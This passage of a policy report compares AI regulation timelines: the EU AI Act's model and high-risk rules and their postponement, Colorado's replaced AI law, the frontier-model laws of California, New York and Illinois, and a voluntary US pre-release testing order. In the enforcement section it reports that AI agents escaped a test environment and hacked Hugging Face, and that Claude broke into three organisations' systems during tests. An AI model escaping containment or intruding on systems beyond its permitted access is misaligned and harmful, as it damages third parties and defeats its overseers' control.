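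Article 55 sets no deadline for evaluating a model. According to a recital, providers should do so particularly before first putting the model on the market, but recitals only guide interpretation. Still, a developer that released an unevaluated model would probably be in breach from the first day, so in practice the duty works as a pre-deployment requirement.

The detailed timing comes from a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission. In its safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out what a signatory must do before release:

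1. Confirm a safety framework, which describes how the company judges and reduces risk. The company must do this within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release.
2. Run lighter tests at set points during development.
3. Carry out a full risk assessment. The company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable, with a margin for error.
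4. If the risks are not acceptable, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The company may not release the model until it finds the risks acceptable.
5. Write a Model Report with the test results and a detailed justification for going ahead.
6. Give the report to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, by the day of release.

The report must include any available reports from independent evaluators. If the company used none, it must show that it met the Code's conditions for not using any. Monitoring after release, incident reports and six-monthly updates come later. If a company deliberately changes a released model in a way that undermines its justification, it must finish a new assessment before users get the changed version.

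If a developer notifies the Commission on 1 March 2027 and plans to release its model on 1 June, it must confirm its framework by 29 March and finish its full assessment before 1 June. The complete Model Report is also due on 1 June, but the Code allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith. The developer must still supply an interim report with its justification. The AI Office could therefore receive the full test results around 22 June, three weeks after the release.

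The company does not need the AI Office's approval for the release. It writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and applies them itself, but the Code requires the criteria to include measurable risk levels based on what the model can do, with at least one level that the model has not reached. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time.

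The Code binds only companies that sign it, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. By February 2026 it had 29 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). ITPro reported that Meta refused to sign. Companies that do not sign must still obey Article 55 and, under the Act's text as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, show the Commission that they have their own adequate means of complying, but the two-week and 15-day limits do not apply to them.

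### From a refusal to a postponement

In July 2025, companies called for a two-year pause in the Act's remaining duties, weeks before its duties for AI models were due to take effect. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the pressure came from both technology businesses and businesses that use their products. The Commission answered that it would not delay for now.

About four months after that answer, on 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed that the duties for high-risk systems start only after it had confirmed that standards or other support were ready. Providers would then have had six months to comply for listed uses and 12 months for products. If the Commission never gave its confirmation, the duties would have started anyway on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

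The standards and many national authorities were late, and so was the Commission. The Act lets the Commission write common specifications as a substitute for standards, but common specifications are among the missing documents listed in the recitals of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed the high-risk rules. In February 2026 the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also overdue.

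Parliament and the Council dropped the trigger and fixed the start dates at the two latest dates it had allowed. The Commission therefore no longer controls the timing, and companies have fixed dates to plan for, but the rules cannot start earlier if the standards are ready sooner. The two institutions reached agreement on 7 May 2026, and the formal votes followed in June.

The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have applied. Lawmakers shortened the usual 20-day gap between publication and entry into force to three days because the regulation would otherwise have entered into force on 13 August, after the duties had applied for eleven days.

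For more than eight months after the proposal, companies expected a later deadline than the one in law. Like carmakers in the 1970s, they could prepare for the legal deadline or count on a delay. Counting on a delay looked much safer than it had for the carmakers, because the regulator itself had asked for it.

The table shows the main dates before and after the amendment.

| Duty or power | First date | Date after the amendment | Slippage |
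|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems, listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk systems, products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, systems on sale before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| The same marks, newer systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Ban on AI that produces sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | New duty |
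| Model duties, new models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | None |
| Commission's powers over model providers | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Model duties, models on sale before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 | None so far |

A second postponement of the high-risk dates is possible. Under the new regulation, the Commission should have supporting measures ready "in due time," but some of the deadlines leave little time before the rules apply. For example, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring systems after sale, three months before the duties start for listed uses. If the standards are late again, companies will be able to make the same argument for a delay that succeeded in 2026.

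### What changed besides the dates

The exemption for systems already on the market makes the delay longer than 16 months for some products. It originally covered high-risk systems put on sale before 2 August 2026, and now covers those put on sale before the new dates. If the company with the job software sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling that version to new customers for years without the assessment that the old timetable would have required before the first sale. The exemption ends if the company significantly changes the design. Systems used by public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 whatever their age.

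The company therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027 and avoid large changes afterwards. This incentive is weaker for software that needs frequent redesign, and nobody yet knows how much change regulators will treat as significant.

The main high-risk regime no longer covers machinery. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028. It may also lift particular AI Act duties for other products if the laws covering those products protect people equally well.

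The same regulation bans certain AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers purpose-built "nudification" apps, and it also prohibits providers from releasing a general image generator without adequate safeguards if users could foreseeably and repeatedly get such images out of it. The recitals mention safeguards such as filtering training data, training a model to refuse and blocking certain prompts.

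The ban therefore works as a new pre-deployment requirement for image generators. Lawmakers gave companies a little over four months' notice and, instead of technical standards, a test that safeguards should match the state of the art. By contrast, the lack of standards was a main reason they postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The ban covers a much narrower problem that was already in the news. In January 2026 the Commission had opened an investigation into the social network X over sexual images linked to its AI tool Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

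The amendment kept the dates for the model rules but removed one way to tighten them. The original Act let the Commission give a code of practice general validity across the EU by approving it through a formal legal act. The amendment ended that power on the ground that codes have limited legal effect. The Commission can still judge a code adequate, and providers can rely on it, but the Commission can no longer use such an act to extend the Code's pre-release timetable to Meta.

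### Enforcement from August to December 2026

*Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes the year before enforcement began as time for providers to work with the AI Office. During that year the Commission could ask a developer for access to a model but could not require it. In May 2026 OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. By then Commission officials had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no power to compel developers, had already tested Mythos.

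The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within four weeks of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, independent testing and how the companies monitor models after release.

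The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. The law had required the summary for new models since August 2025. Some of these companies may have offered only older models, for which the summary is not due until August 2027, but given how many companies there were, many providers seem to have done little while there was no penalty.

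A request under the Act must state its legal basis, set a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

Two incidents from the summer raised the question of how far the rules reach. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. A partner had misconfigured the test environment, giving Claude real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

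The AI Office sent both companies requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European organisations and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. It received the replies on 24 November.

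In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was studying the replies. The Commission had not fined any model provider under the Act.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. On a strict reading, a company that loses control of an unreleased model during a test has broken no duty under the Act, however much damage follows. The opposite reading relies on Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce risks that stem from development. People familiar with the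 Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

If the strict reading is adopted, the Commission could enforce what developers must do by release day but would have little authority over the testing itself. The summer's incidents happened during such tests. A court may have to decide which reading is correct, and that would take years.

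### Why the model dates held

The two sets of rules were treated differently partly because the model rules had a supporting document in time and the high-risk rules did not. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of that document, the Code, and they finished in nine months, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Code was due in May 2025 and came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. At that point the Commission had still not published its guidance on which companies counted as providers. It could therefore have cited late support for developers as a reason to postpone the model rules too.

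The Code was also easier to finish because it carried less legal weight. A company that follows harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the Act, so standards bodies and companies have good reason to argue over each clause. Following the Code brings no such presumption, but it does mean less paperwork, and the European Commission told signatories that its enforcement would focus on whether they kept to the Code.

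The model rules were also easier to keep because only the AI Office had to be ready to enforce them, whereas the high-risk rules needed working authorities in 27 countries. But this can't have been decisive on its own, because lawmakers let new transparency duties start on time even though some of the national authorities that enforce them were late. National authorities became responsible for enforcing these duties, such as telling users that they are talking to a chatbot, on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

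A shortage of outside assessors explains little of the postponement. Lawmakers delayed the rules for listed uses by 16 months and the rules for products by 12, even though products are more likely to need an outside assessor, known as a notified body, and companies assess most listed uses themselves. If the shortage had been the main problem, products would have needed the longer delay. The product rules were already due to start later, so product makers still have eight months more to comply than companies with listed uses.

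The small number of frontier developers probably matters more than any of these. At most a few dozen companies needed to agree on the Code, and fewer still build models with systemic risk. A small office can supervise them, and they have the staff to write long reports. The high-risk rules, by contrast, apply to banks, schools, employers' software suppliers and makers of many kinds of equipment, often small companies without a compliance department. So many firms were unprepared that enforcing the date would have disrupted whole industries, as the EU had feared with medical devices.

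Developers had less reason to fight the August 2025 start date because the original Act already gave them a year without fines. But that does not explain why the Commission's powers took effect on schedule in August 2026, when developers had most reason to object. By November 2025 the duties were already in force, so postponing them would have meant lifting rules that companies were supposed to be obeying. EU lawmakers had done this for custom-made implants in 2023, but it is harder to defend than moving a date that has not yet arrived.

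Parliament and the Council agreed on the amendment on 7 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so public alarm about escaped agents cannot be why they kept the dates for the model rules.

Another explanation is that the strictest model rules fall mostly on American companies, while the high-risk rules fall on European ones that employ European workers and can take their investment elsewhere. France's Mistral is the main exception among the well-known signatories. On this view, EU politicians had less to lose by keeping the model rules. But keeping them also risked a dispute with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. The amendment gave American companies some relief too, because the extra four months for marking AI output helped the large providers of chatbots and image generators. The companies' nationality may have mattered,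 but the public record offers no good way to separate its effect from that of the number of companies affected.

Comparing the high-risk rules with the model rules holds the institutions and the political moment constant, which is more than the product laws allow. But the model rules applied to fewer firms and had a single enforcer, a finished Code and an earlier date, so one cannot tell from the Act which of these would have been enough alone to prevent postponement.

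### Objections to the delay, and to the rules

Opponents of the delay argue that it leaves people exposed to the dangers that justified the law. An applicant rejected by biased software in early 2027 will have no assurance that anyone checked it for bias before selling it. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, but the applicant usually has to suspect the problem and complain. Nobody can quantify the loss as NHTSA could with airbags, because there is no equivalent of crash statistics for biased rankings. In November 2026, civil society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

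Supporters of the delay can reply that a duty without standards or authorities would have done little to protect that applicant. The company would have written its own definition of fair ranking, tested against it and filed the result with no official ready to read it. REACH kept its dates partly by accepting poor dossiers. This argument supports a delay until the standards are ready, as the Commission had proposed. It is a weaker defence of fixed dates, and it doesn't justify exempting every version that reaches the market in the meantime.

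Industry objects that a later date does not change a law it considers excessive. Companies will have to meet the same main requirements in December 2027 as they would have in August 2026. If the problem was the cost of compliance, the delay mostly gives them more time to pay it.

Lawmakers did lighten some duties. They narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient. Companies must now support their staff in learning about AI, rather than ensure that staff understand it, and concessions for small firms now extend to somewhat larger ones. These changes don't resolve the complaints of businesses that think the list of high-risk uses is too long or that self-assessment costs too much, so those businesses still have reason to press for repeal or another extension before December 2027.

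Companies that prepared on time have a different complaint. A supplier that finished its assessment by August 2026 paid for it 16 months before its competitors had to. A competitor that launches its system by November 2027 and doesn't change the design afterwards may never have to pay for an assessment.

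## US state AI laws: Colorado against California, New York and Illinois

Colorado adopted an AI law in May 2024 and replaced it two years later, before anyone had enforced it. California's law on frontier models took effect on time in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Colorado regulated the many businesses that build or use AI to make decisions about people, while the other three states regulated only the few companies that train the largest models.

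### What Colorado required in 2024

The original Act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), covered "high-risk" AI systems, defined as those that make or substantially influence decisions about education, jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. It was meant to prevent these systems from discriminating. It placed some duties on developers, which build the systems, and others on deployers, the businesses that use them.

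An employer that used software to rank job applicants would have been a deployer. From 1 February 2026 it would have had to run a risk management programme and assess the software's impact every year. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees would have been exempt from these duties under certain conditions.

Colorado's Act required a developer to describe how it had evaluated its system for performance and discrimination before offering it to deployers, which in practice meant doing some evaluation. It did not require a licence, an outside assessor or any particular test. The deployer's impact assessment was less clearly a pre-deployment requirement, because the Act did not specify whether the deployer had to finish it before first using the system.

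### A five-month delay

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to National Law Review. Companies therefore knew from the day he signed it that he wanted changes, and they had more than 20 months before the start date to press for them.

In August 2025 Colorado lawmakers met in a special session to deal with a budget shortfall that followed a federal spending law. They also used the session to move the Act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Byte Back, a legal blog, reported that the delay followed significant resistance from technology companies and other businesses. Businesses said the law was complex and they were not ready, according to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024, since updated).

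Colorado had less reason than the EU to delay over missing standards, because its Act pointed companies to two existing risk management frameworks, one from the US standards institute NIST and one from the International Organization for Standardization. The Act let the attorney general write more detailed rules but set no deadline, so companies could still complain that they did not know exactly what to do.

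The delay did not change any of the law's duties. Byte Back noted at the time that the delay gave companies a few more months to comply with the law and legislators a few more months to amend it.

### The replacement of May 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the Act in federal court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. Four days later, senators introduced a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), known as SB 189. Polis signed it on 14 May. Senator Robert Rodriguez was the lead sponsor of both the 2024 Act and SB 189.

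SB 189 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and on a plain reading it leaves the old Act in place until then. The old duties would therefore have begun on 30 June 2026, but enforcement was unlikely. Only the attorney general could enforce the old Act, and he said he would not do so that summer while the new law had yet to take effect, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*. In less than a year, Colorado's Act was deferred in four ways: by a new date, a court order, enforcement discretion and a weaker law.

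The table compares the main duties.

| Subject | 2024 Act | SB 189 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must use reasonable care | No separate duty, but existing discrimination law still applies |
| Evaluation before sale | Developer must describe how it evaluated the system for performance and discrimination | Developer must describe known limitations and risks |
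| Other information for deployers | Uses, training data, limits and monitoring | Similar, plus notice of important updates |
| Risk management programme | Deployer must have one and review it regularly | None |
| Impact assessment | Every year, and within 90 days of a major change | None |
| Review for discrimination | Every year | None |
| Public statement about high-risk systems | Developers and deployers must publish one | None |
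| Telling the attorney general about discrimination | Within 90 days | None |
| Notice to the person before a decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons, the system's role, and the data used | The decision and the system's role within 30 days, with details of the data on request |
| Correcting personal data | Required | Required |
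| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Required unless obvious | No general duty |
| Chance to fix a breach | A defence for firms that find and fix it themselves and follow a recognised framework | Usually 60 days after a notice, until 2030, but not for knowing or repeated breaches |

SB 189 mostly kept the rights of people who have already received an unfavorable decision, but it removed the duties to look for discrimination before anyone complained. An employer must tell a rejected applicant what part the software played in the decision, but neither the employer nor the developer has to check whether the software treats groups of applicants differently.

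In some respects the new law is stricter. The attorney general must write rules on explanations, data correction and human review. A court hearing a discrimination claim must divide fault between developer and deployer, and Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, notes that neither can use a contract to pass on the cost of its own discrimination. But the firm also lists new accommodations for health care, insurance, lending and education. The legislature also expected enforcement to take little work. It gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year and assumed the department would need two-fifths of one extra employee.

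### How the delay made room for a weaker law

If the Act had taken effect in February, companies would have needed their programmes and assessments in place before lawmakers considered its replacement. Companies that had paid for this work would have gained less from repeal. Applicants would already have had rights under the Act, and lawmakers would have had to take some of those rights away. The delay to June put the effective date after the 2026 session, so lawmakers could rewrite the Act before it took effect.

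Delay also weakened the usual pressure on companies to prepare. The governor had asked for changes, the legislature had already moved the date once, and business groups wanted further changes. A company that spent heavily on impact assessments in early 2026 would have spent the money on work the law later stopped requiring. In the EU, companies that waited for the high-risk rules expected to face much the same requirements later.

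The delay alone was probably not enough to end the Act. Lawmakers had been trying to revise it since Polis signed it, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), and the replacement had broad bipartisan support. The lawsuit might have stopped the Act even if the Act had taken effect in February. But the extra months gave opponents a legislative session and a court case in which to defeat the Act before its first duty applied.

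### The federal threat

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome." He also told the Department of Commerce to explore withholding broadband funds from states with "onerous" laws. Colorado's Act was an obvious target because it imposed duties on ordinary businesses.

It is hard to say how much this pressure mattered. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws by July 2026, down from 39 at the same point in 2025. The number of laws fell proportionally less, from 121 to 109. States that had not yet enacted one had been promised more broadband money on average, $921 million against $742 million, which would be consistent with their holding back for fear of losing it. But counting California, which was expected to legislate later in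 the year, among the states with laws would reverse the difference. Brennen found no simple pattern by party or funding.

Local businesses in Colorado opposed the law, and the governor had doubts about it, before the order was issued. Federal pressure may have strengthened the case for repeal, but legislators already had their own reasons.

The order also left the states' frontier laws in place. In June 2026 the administration issued another order adopting a voluntary approach to frontier safety that resembled the state laws, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). OpenAI went further that month and proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Its proposal would also have stopped states from adding their own duties, so it was partly a bid for protection from stricter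 laws.

### California drops the release test

California's first attempt to regulate frontier models, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024. It would have required developers to assess the most expensive models before release and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade association CCIA, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk.

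Newsom asked for an approach based on evidence about how AI systems were developing, and a state working group wrote a report on how to do this. This led to SB 53, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls a pared-down successor. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect three months later.

California's SB 53 does not require a frontier model to pass a safety test before release. A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. After release, it must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

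California's law can create a testing duty indirectly, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A company that promises to test whether each of its models could help with biological weapons would break the law if it skipped the test. The law does not define a sufficient test, so a company that promises less testing is required to do less.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California's law falls far short of what is needed to protect the public from catastrophe. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the law with ten principles for governing AI and finds only partial or vague agreement. The main defence of the law is that legislators cannot yet write good detailed rules. John Bailey argues this in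 the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states' laws. He calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published just over a year after SB 53 passed, broadly agrees. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence on risks for later policy, with companies designing their own safeguards and disclosing the evidence behind them, and government bodies checking their claims. The report finds that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. It also treats some basic questions as open, including how detailed a safety framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

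Most of the report's writers worked outside the industry, though one has since joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The report's list of open questions helps explain how SB 53 could take effect on time. Companies could publish frameworks before anyone had settled what a good one contains, much as chemical companies could file REACH dossiers before ECHA examined the data.

### New York drops its bar on dangerous releases

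The New York legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote at the time that the bill "would bar model releases that pose certain risks." If this text had become law unchanged, New York would have had a true pre-deployment requirement, under which a release could be found unlawful.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that they introduced the amendment in January 2026 and that it became law in March, bringing New York "neatly into alignment with California."

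The amendments removed the bar on dangerous releases. The Paypers (2026) lists the amended Act's main duties as publishing safety frameworks and transparency reports and reporting critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The list includes no ban on releasing a model, and SB 53, on which New York based its amended Act, has none either. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the remaining differences between the two laws as minor but meaningful.

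Colorado changed its law after missing the first start date, whereas New York agreed to weaken its law before the governor signed it. Measuring delay from the final start date would therefore leave out the largest concession in New York. It would also leave out the higher testing threshold that the chemical industry won before REACH became law.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its transparency and reporting duties resemble those in California and New York, but it also requires developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. According to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026), no other US jurisdiction had required such audits. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes them as annual compliance checks that begin in 2028.

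Under an annual audit, a developer can release a model before an auditor examines how it prepared the release. If the auditor finishes in January 2028 and the developer releases a new model in February, the next audit might not cover that release until almost a year later. The prospect of an audit could still make the developer more careful, particularly if it has to keep records of every test.

The table separates what a developer must have ready by release from what comes later.

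| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Time from signing to start | 3 months | 12 months | 6 months, and about 18 months to the first audits |
| Ready by release | Safety framework and transparency report | Safety framework and transparency report | Similar documents |
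| Reported later | Critical incidents within 15 days | Critical incidents within 72 hours | Critical incidents |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

The California, New York and Illinois laws apply to very few companies. New York's threshold is annual revenue above $500 million, and few companies both earn that much and train frontier models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* finds that the New York and California laws have largely identical scope. Colorado's Act covered employers, lenders, landlords, schools and their software suppliers, probably many thousands of organisations.

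The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and California can seek up to $1 million per violation. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine for a first violation in either state would be 0.01 percent of revenue, while the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of turnover. A regulator could realistically collect the state fines, unlike the ruinous penalties in the US car emissions law, but a developer could treat them as a minor cost and may be more concerned about damage to its reputation.

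### Whether lighter duties explain the dates

The frontier laws may have kept their dates because they required less. The most direct evidence is from California, where SB 1047 would have made release depend on a judgement about risk and never became law, while SB 53 required developers to publish documents and took effect on time. New York dropped a similar judgement about risk and adopted California's duties instead. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around publishing and implementing safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

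Lighter duties also made enforcement more plausible. Large developers had already made voluntary safety commitments, so they could adapt their existing documents. If California had enforced SB 53 the day it took effect, no widely used product would have had to leave the market.

Colorado's 2024 Act also required mainly paperwork. Companies needed no approval and did not depend on an assessor who might be late, yet the Act did not start in February 2026 as planned, so requiring mainly paperwork is not enough to protect a start date. The Act involved more work than SB 53, because businesses had to look for discrimination and take reasonable care to prevent it. The number and type of companies covered also seem to have mattered. Thousands of local businesses can put more pressure on a state legislature than a few developers can, and many of those businesses had never written an AI risk assessment.

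Colorado gave companies almost seven times as long to prepare as California did, but the extra time did not help its law. It may have hurt the law by giving opponents two more legislative sessions and a chance to sue. California's three months left developers little time to campaign against SB 53, though they also had less reason to.

California is the only one of the three states whose start date has arrived, so it provides the only evidence that frontier laws take effect on schedule. There is also selection bias, because a governor vetoed or lawmakers removed the strictest frontier duties, so those duties never had a start date to miss.

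The start dates of Colorado's new law and Illinois's audits should help show whether the weight of a duty or the number of companies it covers better explains postponement. Colorado's law gives lighter duties to many businesses, while Illinois's audits give a heavier duty to a few developers. If Colorado starts on time and Illinois does not, the weight of the duty probably matters more. The reverse result would favour the number of companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could still delay Colorado's law, SB 189. In that case, Colorado's date would be weak evidence for either explanation.

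### What can still slip

The Illinois audits are the most exposed to postponement, because they depend on a profession that barely exists. Auditors need agreed methods, but *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Auditors also need to be independent of the developers that pay them. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026) reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators.

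California has begun to develop a profession of independent AI auditors without requiring anyone to use them. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes two laws that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. The first requires people who audit compliance with California's AI laws to register from January 2029. It also bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work or auditing a company in which they have an interest that could impair their judgement. The second creates a voluntary state credential for auditing organisations. Newsom then ordered officials to meet some deadlines about a year early and asked experts whether to place evaluators inside the leading developers.

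Even with the faster timetable, these rules may not arrive before the first Illinois audits. Illinois could adopt them or accept auditors that follow existing professional standards. If it does neither, developers could argue in 2027 that they cannot identify a qualified auditor, as medical device makers argued about notified bodies.

That argument would be weaker than it was for devices. A few developers need only a few audit teams, and an auditor can check whether a company followed its own framework without deciding whether the model is safe. A late annual audit also doesn't have to take any product off the market. But for the same reason, legislators could postpone the audits without the public noticing much difference, so developers might not need a strong argument.

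New York's date is less likely to be postponed. The state has already opened a registration portal, which large developers must use by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers. Developers can register and publish their frameworks even if the state is not ready to review them.

Even if New York's RAISE Act starts on time, official review of developers' safety frameworks could be delayed. A new body, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust, will implement the Act and oversee large developers, and a new research centre at Binghamton University will help it review the frameworks. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital, but it must still find people who can judge a frontier developer's safety work. If the office and the centre take a year to become effective, developers would spend that year publishing frameworks that no official had examined closely.

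## US federal pre-release testing: a duty not yet enacted

California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier AI laws by July 2026. Congress had enacted none, and in early December developers still had no federal duty to test a frontier model before releasing it in the United States. President Trump planned to sign an order on pre-release review in May but backed out, then signed a weaker one in June. Ten days later, his administration used export law to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

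### The order Trump did not sign

Talk of mandatory testing followed the debut of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic limited access to the model because it feared that hackers could use it to attack critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), and the White House began considering an executive order.

The government already had a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. CAISI relied on voluntary agreements with developers, including some made in May. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes nearly two years of work with government partners on testing models before release.

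Late on 19 May, the White House shared a draft order with companies. It called on developers to submit certain frontier models for government review at least 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Accounts of its legal force differ. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the proposed testing as mandatory, but Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) describes the expected framework as voluntary, and Semafor reported that the draft would not have created a licensing regime. The testing was more likely voluntary, because an executive order mainly directs federal agencies, and a president usually needs a statute to impose a new duty on private companies.

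Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed the signing hours beforehand. He told reporters that he disliked certain aspects of the order and did not want to do anything that would stop the United States from leading China in AI (Burg, 2026, *Trump Postpones Executive Order on AI*). David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had called him that day to object. Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whose companies develop advanced models, also called. According to Semafor's sources, the three men found support among officials at the National Economic Council and the vice president's staff. OpenAI, however, supported the order.

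Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) cites one source who said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation." Most of what is known about the lobbying comes from unnamed people, some of whom may have wanted credit for stopping the order. But Trump's public explanation also differed from the usual arguments for postponement, such as that developers needed time to prepare or that CAISI lacked staff. A weaker order could have answered his objection, but a later start date would not have.

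### Thirty days, by invitation

Trump signed the revised order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process with four parts:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."
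2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that definition.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The table compares the order with the draft from May.

| | May draft | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Review period | At least 90 days | Up to 30 days |
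| Period ends at | Release | Release to trusted partners |
| Legal force | Voluntary in most accounts, mandatory in one | Voluntary |
| Licensing | None, according to Semafor | The order expressly authorises none |
| Outcome | Postponed on 21 May | Signed |

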